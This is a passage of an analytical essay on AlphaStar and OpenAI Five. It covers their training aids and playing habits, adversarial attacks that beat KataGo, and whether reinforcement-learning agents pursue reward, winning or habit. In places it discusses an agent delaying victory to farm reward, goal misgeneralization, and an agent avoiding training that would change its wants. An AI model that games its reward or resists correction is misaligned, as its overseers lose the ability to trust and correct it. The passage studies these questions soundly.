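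Rerun used the final set-up, which reflected ten months of lessons about which inputs, settings and randomisations worked, so its low compute use does not show how little compute an agent would need to learn Dota 2 without help. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have trained Rerun first. Raiman and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though in practice the team would probably have made fewer changes.

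### Did the aids supply knowledge or save time?

The scripts, shaped reward and randomisation may have given OpenAI Five human knowledge that it didn't get from replays. Alternatively, they may mostly have saved time, and the agent could eventually have learned without them.

Several experiments suggest that the aids saved time. Lane assignments made little difference, and an agent rewarded only for winning still learned to beat the hand-written bot. According to the developers in nadipity's session, the network also learned to manage its inventory about as well as the script did, but they went back to the script because the agent's training had become unstable shortly before the OG match. They also had promising results with learned item builds but ran out of time to use them. Berner and colleagues believe that the agent would ultimately have played better without the scripts.

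But these experiments removed one aid at a time. When OpenAI rewarded an agent only for winning, it kept the rest of the set-up the same, so the agent still followed human-written item builds and trained in randomised games. Its rating of 155 shows how well an agent could play without the shaped reward, but is little evidence of how well it could play without human knowledge. No version reached professional level without all three aids, and the team did not report trying to train one.

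Randomisation and lane assignments shaped the agent's experience only during training, but the scripts still chose its items when it beat OG. Human knowledge about items was therefore part of the finished player, even if the network could have learned to choose them itself with more time. The scripts did not cover movement, fighting or teamwork. The network learned those skills from its own games, using a reward based on which results people considered good.

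## Which habits and weaknesses can be traced to the training?

OpenAI Five never trained on human games, yet it learned to divide gold among its heroes much as people do. So when AlphaStar plays like a person, the cause may be the human replays it learned from, but it may also be the game itself or the limits on how the agent sees and acts.

### Did AlphaStar copy useless clicks?

People argued most about AlphaStar's clicking. After DeepMind revealed in January 2019 that its agents had beaten Wünsch and Komincz, critics called the matches unfair because, as Garisto reported, AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). Many of a professional's actions do nothing, such as repeated clicks on the same spot, which players call spam clicking.

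In an essay summarised by Boing Boing, Aleksi Pietikäinen suggested that the network had copied spam clicking from human replays and could not unlearn it. In his account, DeepMind then had to loosen the limit on clicks, and the agents developed strategies that depended on superhuman bursts of speed.

AlphaStar's developers acknowledged at the time that imitation often led the agents to repeat move commands needlessly. The limit on the agents' actions was also loose, allowing 50 in five seconds. But needless clicks don't help win battles, so copying them cannot by itself explain the agents' success. Reinforcement learning must also have taught the agents to use the spare actions productively.

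Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and Komincz 270. Over their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 and Komincz 615. Komincz hit his peak early on by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, which had little effect on the game, while AlphaStar hit its peak in battle.

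Over the five games, Korzekwa found 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds of combat, with no spam clicking. In 15 games between professionals, he found no player who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions per minute in combat. So AlphaStar probably did not learn its fastest fighting from replays.

Spam may still have survived elsewhere in its play. The formulas for the KL penalty showed that an agent tends to choose equally good options about as often as humans do. When the agent has actions to spare, repeating a move command makes no difference, so neither the reward nor the penalty discourages it. In battle, the repeated command takes the place of a useful action, so the reward for winning discourages it. This would explain why the developers saw spam while Korzekwa found none in the fastest fights.

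The claim that DeepMind was forced to loosen the limit is weaker. People who replied to the essay pointed out that DeepMind could have removed useless clicks from the replays or penalized the agent slightly for each click. A later test also counts against the claim. Vinyals and colleagues had the supervised agent play against itself under various limits, and the final limit of 22 actions in five seconds did not reduce its chance of winning. That limit did not count duplicate actions. The test used a later version of AlphaStar, so it doesn't establish what DeepMind faced in 2018, but it shows that an agent trained on human clicking could play under a strict limit.

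On Battle.net, AlphaStar Final acted more slowly than the people it met.

| Race | AlphaStar's average APM | Humans' average APM | AlphaStar's 99.9th percentile | Humans' 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

Both AlphaStar and the humans acted fastest when playing Zerg. Any competent Zerg player would probably show a higher action count, because Zerg players produce units in large batches. Korzekwa describes a top player doing so by pressing or holding one key. The shared pattern is therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar copied a human habit.

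### Traces of the interface

Vinyals and colleagues say the human prior kept AlphaStar from exploiting its freedom to select units anywhere. They cite Wünsch, who wrote that AlphaStar's control was precise without feeling superhuman, but he did not discuss how it selected units, or why. The camera may have been the cause instead. AlphaStar saw full detail only within the camera's view and could aim some actions only there, which made distant units less useful to command.

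Imitation could pass on only the habits that the interface allowed. In summer 2019, players shared recordings of games against opponents they believed were AlphaStar. Korzekwa noted that these opponents never used control groups, the numbered sets of units that strong human players constantly switch between. AlphaStar had learned from replays of people who used control groups, but it could select any set of units directly, so it didn't need them.

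The range of units AlphaStar built shows what it learned from imitation more clearly than what it kept through later training. Vinyals and colleagues plotted the units that the Protoss supervised agent and the final agent each built when playing against itself. They note that the supervised agent can build every unit, but do not say the same of the final agent. Even if the final agent built fewer types of unit, it might have dropped weak units rather than lost useful skills. What an agent builds against itself also depends on which units its own strategy makes worth building.

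More surprisingly, doubling or removing the action limit lowered the agent's rating by 120 to 150 points in Vinyals and colleagues' ablations. By their formulas, the faster agent would win only 36 to 42 per cent of its games against one with the normal limit. Halving the limit lowered the rating by just 4 points, while cutting it to a tenth lowered it by 395.

Loosening the limit on how fast an agent can act cannot make its best possible play worse, because the agent can still act slowly. If the drop in performance was more than chance, it must have come from what the agent learned in the time available. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent more of their training on fine control of units and less on learning varied strategies.

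Wünsch described a similar change in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. He said the agents' style was "a little bit degenerate" before DeepMind tightened the limits, and that they often relied on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack. Afterwards he quickly saw more varied strategies. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* also describes one early agent that massed Disruptors, which fire explosive charges, and others that massed Stalkers able to teleport short distances.

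The early league rewarded some agents for building particular units, so their one-sided armies may have come from those rewards as well as from their speed. The ablation is better evidence than Wünsch's recollection because it changed only the limit, although it measured strength and did not count strategies.

One of AlphaStar's defensive habits may also come from the exploiters. Wünsch showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall. Vinyals credited reinforcement learning and "especially" the exploiters, which would have slipped through any hole. Human players plug gaps this way too, so AlphaStar could have learned the habit from replays and kept it because exploiters beat agents that stopped doing it. Testing Vinyals's explanation would require comparing the walls of agents trained with and without exploiters.

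### How OpenAI Five came to resemble people

Berner and colleagues say OpenAI Five's style is hard to analyse rigorously, and their description of it draws on comments from human players. Early in training, the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. If it gained an early lead, it often won in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided fights, the agent fell behind and could not recover, losing games that often lasted more than 45 minutes.

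A short discount horizon may have encouraged OpenAI Five's early fighting style. A reward ten minutes away counted for about 0.005 per cent of an immediate one at the original horizon of 60 seconds, and 49 per cent at the final horizon of 840 seconds, so the early agent had little reason to prepare for the late game. But the horizon can't fully explain the style, because gold brought a reward as soon as a hero gained it. The early courier rule, which kept heroes supplied with healing items, may also have encouraged fighting. OpenAI changed the horizon, the couriers and team spirit during the same run, so we can't tell from the timing what caused the change in style.

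As the agent improved, it began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams commonly do. Rising team spirit (τ) may explain this, since it gave a weak hero more reason to leave gold to a strong one that could use it better. The agent also learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind.

A script in OpenAI Five made the poorest heroes buy the team's shared items, as they do in human play, which also helped concentrate resources on the richer heroes. Some human knowledge could therefore have shaped how the team divided resources without the network copying human games. Concentrating resources may also just be a good way to win that people and the program discovered separately.

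The hero forecasts are a clearer example of the network resembling human players without imitating them. Before either team had picked a hero, the network gave the Radiant side, one of the two starting corners, a 54 per cent chance of winning if it picked first. Dota 2 players also believed that Radiant had an advantage. The network had learned this from its own games, on the same uneven map that people play on. Like human players, it also rated the hero Sniper highly.

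OpenAI Five gave the hero Earthshaker a low rating. Berner and colleagues explain that the agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, an ability that throws up a long ridge of earth. Earthshaker therefore did worse than other heroes in training games, and the network predicted this. The rating reflected how well the agent played Earthshaker, not necessarily how strong the hero would be with a more skilled player. The weakness looks like a limit of skill rather than a lack of practice, since the agent played randomly chosen heroes throughout training and so played Earthshaker often.

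The final version of OpenAI Five also moved its heroes back and forth between areas of the map much more than human teams do. People usually assign heroes to areas and change the assignments only occasionally. Training with random lane assignments could have made OpenAI Five's heroes more flexible. The difference may also come from how human teams coordinate. Five people have to agree on a plan, and fixed areas reduce how much they have to discuss. Five copies of one network, sharing almost all their information, had less need for fixed areas.

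OpenAI Five also readily used abilities that take a long time to recharge, while people tend to save them for a better opportunity. Discounting future rewards would encourage this, though by the end of training the pressure to act at once was modest. At a horizon of 60 seconds, an opportunity two minutes away has to be worth more than seven times as much as the present one to justify waiting. At the final horizon of 840 seconds, it has to be worth only 15 per cent more, or 28 per cent more for rewards other than winning, which also shrank as the game went on.

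People may save their abilities for too long, since an unused ability is not recharging. Comparing agents trained with different horizons could show how much of the agents' habit of using abilities sooner came from discounting. Berner and colleagues made such a comparison but measured only how often the agents won.

The agent's willingness to attack with badly wounded heroes is harder to attribute to the shaped reward, which penalized the loss of a hero's last hit points most heavily and so should have encouraged caution. Berner and colleagues instead thought the agent had a finely tuned sense of when such an attack was worth the risk.

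### How people beat AlphaStar

Komincz beat an AlphaStar prototype in a live game on 24 January 2019. DeepMind had trained this version to use a camera, unlike the agents that had beaten him in December. Komincz repeatedly used a flying transport to threaten AlphaStar's base. According to Irpan, the agent responded by marching its army back and forth across the map, which wasted time. Viewers noticed that it chased the transport with Oracles, which cannot shoot at aircraft, when a single Phoenix could have shot the transport down.

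The trick worked several times within one game, but Komincz did not get a rematch. In the ten earlier games, he and Wünsch had faced a new agent each time, so, as The Escapist pointed out, a player who spotted a weakness could not exploit it in the next game. Irpan suggested a long series against one agent to test whether a professional could learn to exploit it.

Korzekwa thought the camera and a lack of training were probably the main reasons for the defeat. The prototype had trained for only as long as the agents that beat Wünsch, and those had lost 94 per cent of their training games against the agents that later beat Komincz. The camera also made the game harder. In Vinyals and colleagues' tests, supervised agents with a camera beat the Elite bot in 87 per cent of games, compared with 96 per cent for those without one.

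Korzekwa could not rule out that the agent had never practised against this kind of harassment. If it hadn't, training against harassment should have fixed the problem, whereas a general lack of skill would have called for more training of any kind. A narrow learned goal explains the agent's play less well, because an agent with the wrong goal should still pursue it competently, and chasing aircraft with units that can't shoot them serves no obvious goal.

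The strange behaviour in the summer 2019 games is harder to classify. According to Korzekwa, the suspected AlphaStar accounts sometimes trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, or crowded their armies into dangerous passages. They also stuck to failing strategies. Training with z could have contributed to this persistence, because it rewarded the main agents for following a strategy chosen before the game, whatever the opponent did. But an agent might also persist because it failed to notice what the opponent was doing. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing main agents trained with and without z, if they counted changes of plan as well as wins.

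The Dutch player and commentator Lowko beat one of the suspected AlphaStar accounts and published his analysis of the game. Near the end, his opponent lifted its buildings into the air and dropped workers into his base to fight, although it had clearly lost. People usually concede in such positions, so AlphaStar would have had few replays of them to learn from. The reward could also have encouraged it to hold on, because a draw was worth more than a loss and a player with buildings left has not yet lost.

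Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar also sometimes blew up its own units. These examples come from observers who picked out memorable mistakes, so they don't show how often AlphaStar made them or whether an opponent could provoke them. The Battle.net games didn't test this directly either.

Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) describes how visitors to Blizzard's convention in California could play against AlphaStar in November 2019. Spectators reported that AlphaStar also beat Joona "Serral" Sotala, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, but that he could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keys. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar was the better player, and his one win is not enough to show a weakness that others could exploit.

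### The 42 games that OpenAI Five lost

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public partly to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. Of 3,193 teams, 29 won at least once. They won 42 games in total, so 13 of the wins came from teams that had already beaten it.

Some teams were evidently better than others at beating OpenAI Five, since luck alone would probably have produced fewer repeat wins. The teams played an average of 2.3 games each, and OpenAI Five lost about one game in 170. If every team had the same chance of winning each game, and games were spread fairly evenly among teams, we would expect fewer than one repeat win.

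The repeat wins do not show whether those teams had found a tactic that kept working or were unusually strong and played many games. If a tactic was responsible, weaker teams that copied it should also have started to win. Copying the opening moves of teams that were simply stronger would have helped much less.

### What an attack on Go programs adds

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a much more direct test of KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an adversary solely to defeat it. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general.

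The adversary's best-known method is the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo keeps estimating that it is very likely to win until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs, so it is a repeatable exploit, unlike Komincz's single win.

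Self-play had apparently not given KataGo enough practice against such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether more practice would solve the problem, using hand-made positions and repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. They also tried a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them. Most of the reliable new attacks were still versions of the cyclic attack.

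Opponents missing from its training explain only part of KataGo's weakness, because even after training on examples of the attack, the networks did not learn a defence that covered its variations. KataGo's misplaced confidence also suggests that it evaluated the position wrongly rather than pursued a goal other than winning.

AlphaStar's main exploiters resembled the Go adversary, but they were reset frequently and trained against an opponent that kept changing, while the Go adversary could keep training against a fixed one. A failed attack on a frozen copy of AlphaStar Final would have been better evidence of robustness than the exploiters' declining success.

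OpenAI Five trained without exploiters, and its public opponents averaged only a few games each in which to find a weakness. Neither team reported training an adversary against its finished agent. Choi warns that strategies an agent develops without interacting with people may not be relevant against human players. The Go results also show that people can learn an attack that a machine has discovered.

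## Did the finished networks aim at reward, at winning, or at neither?

Ordinary games seldom show what AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were aiming at, because most of what earned them reward also helped them win.

For AlphaStar, reward and winning are nearly the same, because it had no human strategy to follow on Battle.net. OpenAI Five could have aimed at winning, at the events that earned it reward, or at the reward itself. Either network might also have had habits without any aim.

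### Why training might produce reward maximisers

Textbooks usually describe reward as the agent's goal. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*). Sutton and Barto add that an agent can try to maximise reward without reaching the maximum.

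This language relies on the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Abel and colleagues explain that this works only for goals that satisfy five conditions. One is that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, including outcomes that seem to have no common measure. OpenAI's designers made such a ranking when they gave a barracks 6 points and a win 5. But the hypothesis concerns whether a designer can express a goal as a reward, and a network trained on that reward may still not adopt the goal.

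The usual argument that a network will adopt the goal it was trained on relies on selection. Because training strengthens whatever led to more reward than expected, the resulting policy should act much like a reward maximiser in the situations it trained on, and follow some plausible extension of the reward in similar ones. This is a prediction about behaviour, so it does not require the network to represent reward.

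Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a stronger argument in a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a system understands the world well, it will earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, wherever the two differ. Training should therefore favour the policy that pursues reward.

In OpenAI Five's games, reward and winning differed. By the earlier estimate, a team could gain reward by destroying a barracks even if doing so lowered its chance of winning by 13 percentage points. On Christiano's argument, training pushed the network towards destroying the barracks in such cases. But the network could have come to value destroying barracks without any notion of reward.

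### Reward as a shaper of habits

Alex Turner, who wrote the essay, rejects the inference that an agent aims at reward because training selected it for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In Dota 2, such an agent would give up a win to receive the 5 points normally awarded for one.

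Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens its responses to them. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, and pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again.

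Turner argues that the robot could have been thinking about reward all along without ending up seeking it. It could equally have been thinking about the colour of the walls, yet nobody expects it to seek blue rooms. This comparison is weaker when an agent trains on many tasks, because the walls change from task to task while reward is common to all. Turner accepts that varied training may strengthen thoughts about reward, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each trained on one game.

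He replies that the selection argument would also lead to a false conclusion about people. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most do not make that their main aim. Selection for reward also selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object, training favours seeking exits and seeking red things just as much as seeking reward.

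Christiano thinks the comparison with people is weak because human brains seem to do much besides learning from reward. He also argues that an agent would learn to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched almost perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, defends only the weaker claim that the agent will not necessarily try to maximise reward. If reward and task go together in its early experience, it may come to want either or both. An agent that wanted the task and understood its own training might avoid experiences that would change what it wanted.

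AlphaStar and OpenAI Five received inputs that described the game, not the training process, so neither had much opportunity to learn to aim at the reward number itself. The realistic possibilities are that they aimed at winning, aimed at the events that earned reward, or acted out of habit with no aim.

### The glitch that AlphaStar would never find

Turner also denies that trained agents maximise reward even in their own training games. He imagines a glitch that would give AlphaStar a reward of a million if it performed one exact sequence of 300 actions. AlphaStar would never collect it, because the learning algorithm updates the policy only on what has happened in its games.

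The arithmetic supports him. Each agent in the league processed roughly 190 billion steps. Suppose an agent had a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right action at each of the sequence's 300 steps, which is very generous for a game with about 10²⁶ choices per step. Its chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁴. Even if it began a new attempt at every step of training, its chance of succeeding at least once would be less than 0.4 per cent.

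The example does prove that training need not produce the policy that earns the most reward. In a small real case, OpenAI Five won more often after a team member set 128 leftover parameters to zero, a change that training had not found.

But an agent that wanted only reward would also miss a glitch it had never encountered, so the example does not prove that AlphaStar had some other aim. Sutton and Barto allow for this by distinguishing trying from succeeding.

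Letting the agent discover the glitch would be more informative. AlphaStar's forecast of the match result could ordinarily be wrong by at most 2, so a reward of a million would produce an update about 500,000 times larger than the largest normal one. If the network still worked after that update, it would probably repeat the sequence, but it could be doing so out of habit. To check, researchers would have to change which sequence triggered the reward, tell the agent so through its inputs, and see whether it switched.

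### Goals that happen to fit the training

An agent may also learn a real goal that matches the reward only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from the platform game CoinRun. The agents earned their reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

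In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such goals form. They used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, to train 108 small agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first.

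Nothing in the training had taught the agents how to choose between two objects. Still, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

Elo uses the same kind of formula. Scores fitted on some pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in other pairs about 90 per cent of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross, for instance, would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring.

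Agents also still preferred features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

OpenAI Five's objective also changed during training, as its horizon and team spirit rose over ten months. A preference formed early, such as one for group fights, might therefore have outlasted the conditions that favoured it. The maze result supports this only modestly, because the mazes in the second round contained only the new object, so a lingering preference for the old one didn't reduce those agents' reward. OpenAI Five, however, kept playing against opponents who could exploit a bad preference.

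Consistent choices are also compatible with habit. An agent that always turns towards crosses will rank objects coherently without foreseeing anything.

### Are planning agents different?

The writer Gwern objects that Turner's argument leaves out the most important agents, those that plan. When a program like AlphaZero searches ahead, it uses the values of the positions it reaches to choose its present move. Gwern argues that with enough search, errors in the network's estimates stop affecting its choice, and the program picks whatever leads to the most reward. Go programs show this tendency when they are ahead by giving up territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

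Turner agrees that a program is a reward optimiser if most of its strength comes from a search that scores outcomes by the reward itself. He argues that AlphaZero doesn't fit, because its search is short and relies heavily on values the network has learned. Gwern describes what happens as the search approaches the whole game tree, which no real Go program comes close to covering. So how closely a program resembles a maximiser depends partly on how much of its play comes from search.

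Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five searched ahead while playing, which puts them closer to the agents Turner had in mind. The exception is the separate program that picked OpenAI Five's heroes. People wrote that program to aim at winning, and it chose heroes using only the forecast chance of winning, not gold or towers.

A network can also learn to plan without anyone programming a search into it. If OpenAI Five did, its memory should have contained information about its plans.

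### What OpenAI Five's memory could predict

Each copy of OpenAI Five's network has a memory, called its hidden state. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tested whether this memory held information about the future. They trained small extra networks, called decoders, to read the hidden state and predict events such as the team attacking a particular building.

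The training system handled games in slices of about 34 seconds, so the event that a decoder had to predict often lay outside the slice. Raiman and colleagues solved this much as a value function does. Working backwards through a slice, they gave each moment t a target

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens next and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. At the end of the slice, the decoder's own latest prediction stood in for the part of the game it had not yet seen. An attack 30 seconds away gives a target of about 0.78, and one 90 seconds away gives 0.47. For rewards from kills and gold, they added up the discounted amounts instead, and for the forecast of the winner they used no discount.

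In tests on 1,000 self-play games, the decoders showed that the hidden state carried more information about coming attacks as training went on. The paper's abstract describes evidence of planning "minutes" ahead, but the results show planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside OG's base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the base, but stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. They also predicted deaths that did not happen, for example when a hero narrowly escaped its pursuers.

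These results are consistent with an agent that forms a plan and revises it when the enemy responds, but they do not establish that it planned. If five heroes are walking towards a weak tower behind a wave of creeps, a spectator can predict the attack without knowing their intentions. Raiman and colleagues do not report how well a decoder would have done with only the current observations, so we can't tell how much the memory added.

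Their decoders also predicted enemy attacks, which the network did not control. These predictions kept improving until the end of training, while predictions of the team's own attacks peaked much earlier. The hidden state must therefore have contained forecasts of some events that the agent had not planned.

The memory could also contain such forecasts even if they never guided an action. In the network that Berner and colleagues describe, the same hidden state fed both the choice of actions and the value function. Buildings, kills and gold all brought reward, so the value function had to predict them. Training therefore pushed the memory to hold information about coming attacks.

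### What longer horizons added

An experiment with the discount horizon shows that OpenAI Five could learn from distant consequences. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it, some at 180 seconds and others at longer horizons, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes. The agents with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, though each further increase helped less.

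Lengthening the horizon from 180 seconds to 12 minutes changed the training objective substantially. A reward ten minutes away counts for about 4 per cent of an immediate one at the shorter horizon and 43 per cent at the longer one. Berner and colleagues conclude that training could credit actions correctly over these periods and produce policies that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

A policy can do this without looking ahead. If gathering gold early tends to lead to a stronger position ten minutes later, the value function can learn to rate gold more highly, and the policy can learn to gather it. Training then accounts for effects far in the future, although the network that plays may respond only to the present.

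A longer horizon also made the training objective closer to the goal of winning, because a distant victory counted for more. We would expect the higher win rate if changing the objective changed how the network played, but we can't tell from it whether the network aimed at victory or had acquired better habits.

### Tests that intervene on a plan

Researchers have since developed stronger tests on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game to search. Its network did several rounds of computation before each move.

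Bush and colleagues would say that the agent planned only if they had evidence that it represented future actions, formed and improved a plan from those representations, and used the plan when acting. They began with probes, simple classifiers that used the network's activity at each square to predict where the agent would go and which way it would push each box. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board, a comparison that the OpenAI Five study lacks.

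The predicted routes also became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute. They appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The agent sometimes replaced an obvious but impossible route with a longer one that worked.

Finally, the team altered the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added signals to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent for random signals of similar strength. Similar changes to a box's planned route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random signals.

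In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on harder levels with a network of the same type. For each probe, they measured both how well it predicted the future and how often changing its signal changed the agent's action as intended. The first column gives the F1 score, which is 100 for perfect predictions.

| What the probe predicted | Predictive score (F1) | Intended change in action |
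|---|---|---|
| Which way a box would move | 86 | 49% |
| Which way the agent would move | 72 | 7% |
| Which box came next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target came next | 54 | 5% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but changing the signal it read had almost no effect on what the agent did. The same could be true of a decoder for OpenAI Five. However, a small effect does not prove that the network ignores a signal. Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent's movement in most of their hand-made levels, and later work suggests that the signal for the agent's own path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box.

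That later work is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which traces part of the planning process through the network's weights. The network stores routes in particular sets of units, called channels. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, and others send a negative signal back along it from an obstacle, which removes the last steps and lets another route replace it. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that held routes lowered the agent's success rate by 58 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the other 37 channels.

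The studies disagree about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues saw signs that the agent evaluated alternative routes. The 2024 study found no stored estimate of how good each plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare complete plans and choose the best. Either way, the plans were routes from boxes to targets. The agent's reward also included a small penalty for every step and a bonus for finishing, but the researchers did not find plans expressed as amounts of reward. This fits Turner's view that training builds responses to the task, and shows that those responses can include planning.

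Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban has no opponent and no hidden information, and the layout of the networks they studied matches the squares of the board. OpenAI Five's network was more than a hundred times larger and its memory had no such layout, so finding a plan there would be harder.

### How to test OpenAI Five's aims

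The same approach could still work. Researchers could find the pattern in the hidden state that predicts an attack on one tower, replace it with the pattern for another tower, and watch where the heroes go. They would also need to test random changes of equal size for comparison. They could also alter one hero's memory and see whether the other four follow.

If the heroes changed direction, this would show they had a plan, but not what the plan was for. To tell whether the network aimed at winning or at the events that earned reward, researchers would need situations in which the two conflict. One such situation is when a team is certain to win and is earning far more gold than its opponents, because winning would end that income.

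The reward table allows a rough estimate of when delaying a win would increase an agent's discounted reward. Thirty minutes into a game, with a horizon of 840 seconds, a one-minute delay reduces the discounted reward for winning by about 0.34 and the separate reward for destroying the ancient by about 0.12. Every 1,000 gold that a hero gains on the enemy at that point is worth 1.3. An agent that maximised its reward would therefore delay if its heroes were out-earning the enemy by more than about 360 gold each per minute.

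That is more gold per hero per minute than the kill in the earlier example gave, so the conflict would be rare in normal play. Researchers could create it by giving the agent's team extra income. If the agent put off winning until the extra income ended, this would be good evidence that it tracked the rewarded events. If it finished the game at once, it might have been aiming at victory or just attacking an exposed ancient out of habit.

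### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how far an agent pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a candidate goal with utility U, they predict that the agent chooses action a with probability

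p(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

where β reflects how competently it pursues the goal. They choose the β that gives the best predictions. The formula resembles the optimum for one direction of the KL penalty, with random play in place of human play.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 per cent and has an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess has an average of −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options.

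Applying this to OpenAI Five would be difficult. In a game with many steps, U(a) has to include everything that may follow action a, so researchers would need policies that pursue each candidate goal at various levels of skill. Training even one strong policy for Dota 2 took months. Gold, towers and victory also tend to occur together, so an agent that pursued one of them would score well on all three in ordinary games.

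MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent will appear, by their measure, at least as directed towards that state as towards the outcome. A player who cares only about winning could therefore seem to care just as much about the position ten minutes before the end, which makes intermediate aims harder still to rule out. They also warn that the measure covers only the situations in which they observe the agent and can miss a goal nobody thought to test.

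Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They also add a second mouse to the maze. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each depends on how the other reasons, so the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

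This problem arises in every match of StarCraft and Dota 2. Researchers could avoid some of it by freezing the opponent, as they did when they trained an adversary against KataGo. The opponent then becomes a fixed part of the environment, but the resulting score describes the agent's behaviour only against that opponent. The tennis objection remains, though it matters less when the aim is to compare two particular goals, such as winning sooner and collecting more gold.

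In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone is ambiguous because an agent may fail to reach a goal for lack of skill, so they combine behavioural tests with probes. They asked a language model to find its way across a grid, and in one test they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. A similar test for OpenAI Five could include a building whose loss no longer affected the game.

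### Who could run these tests?

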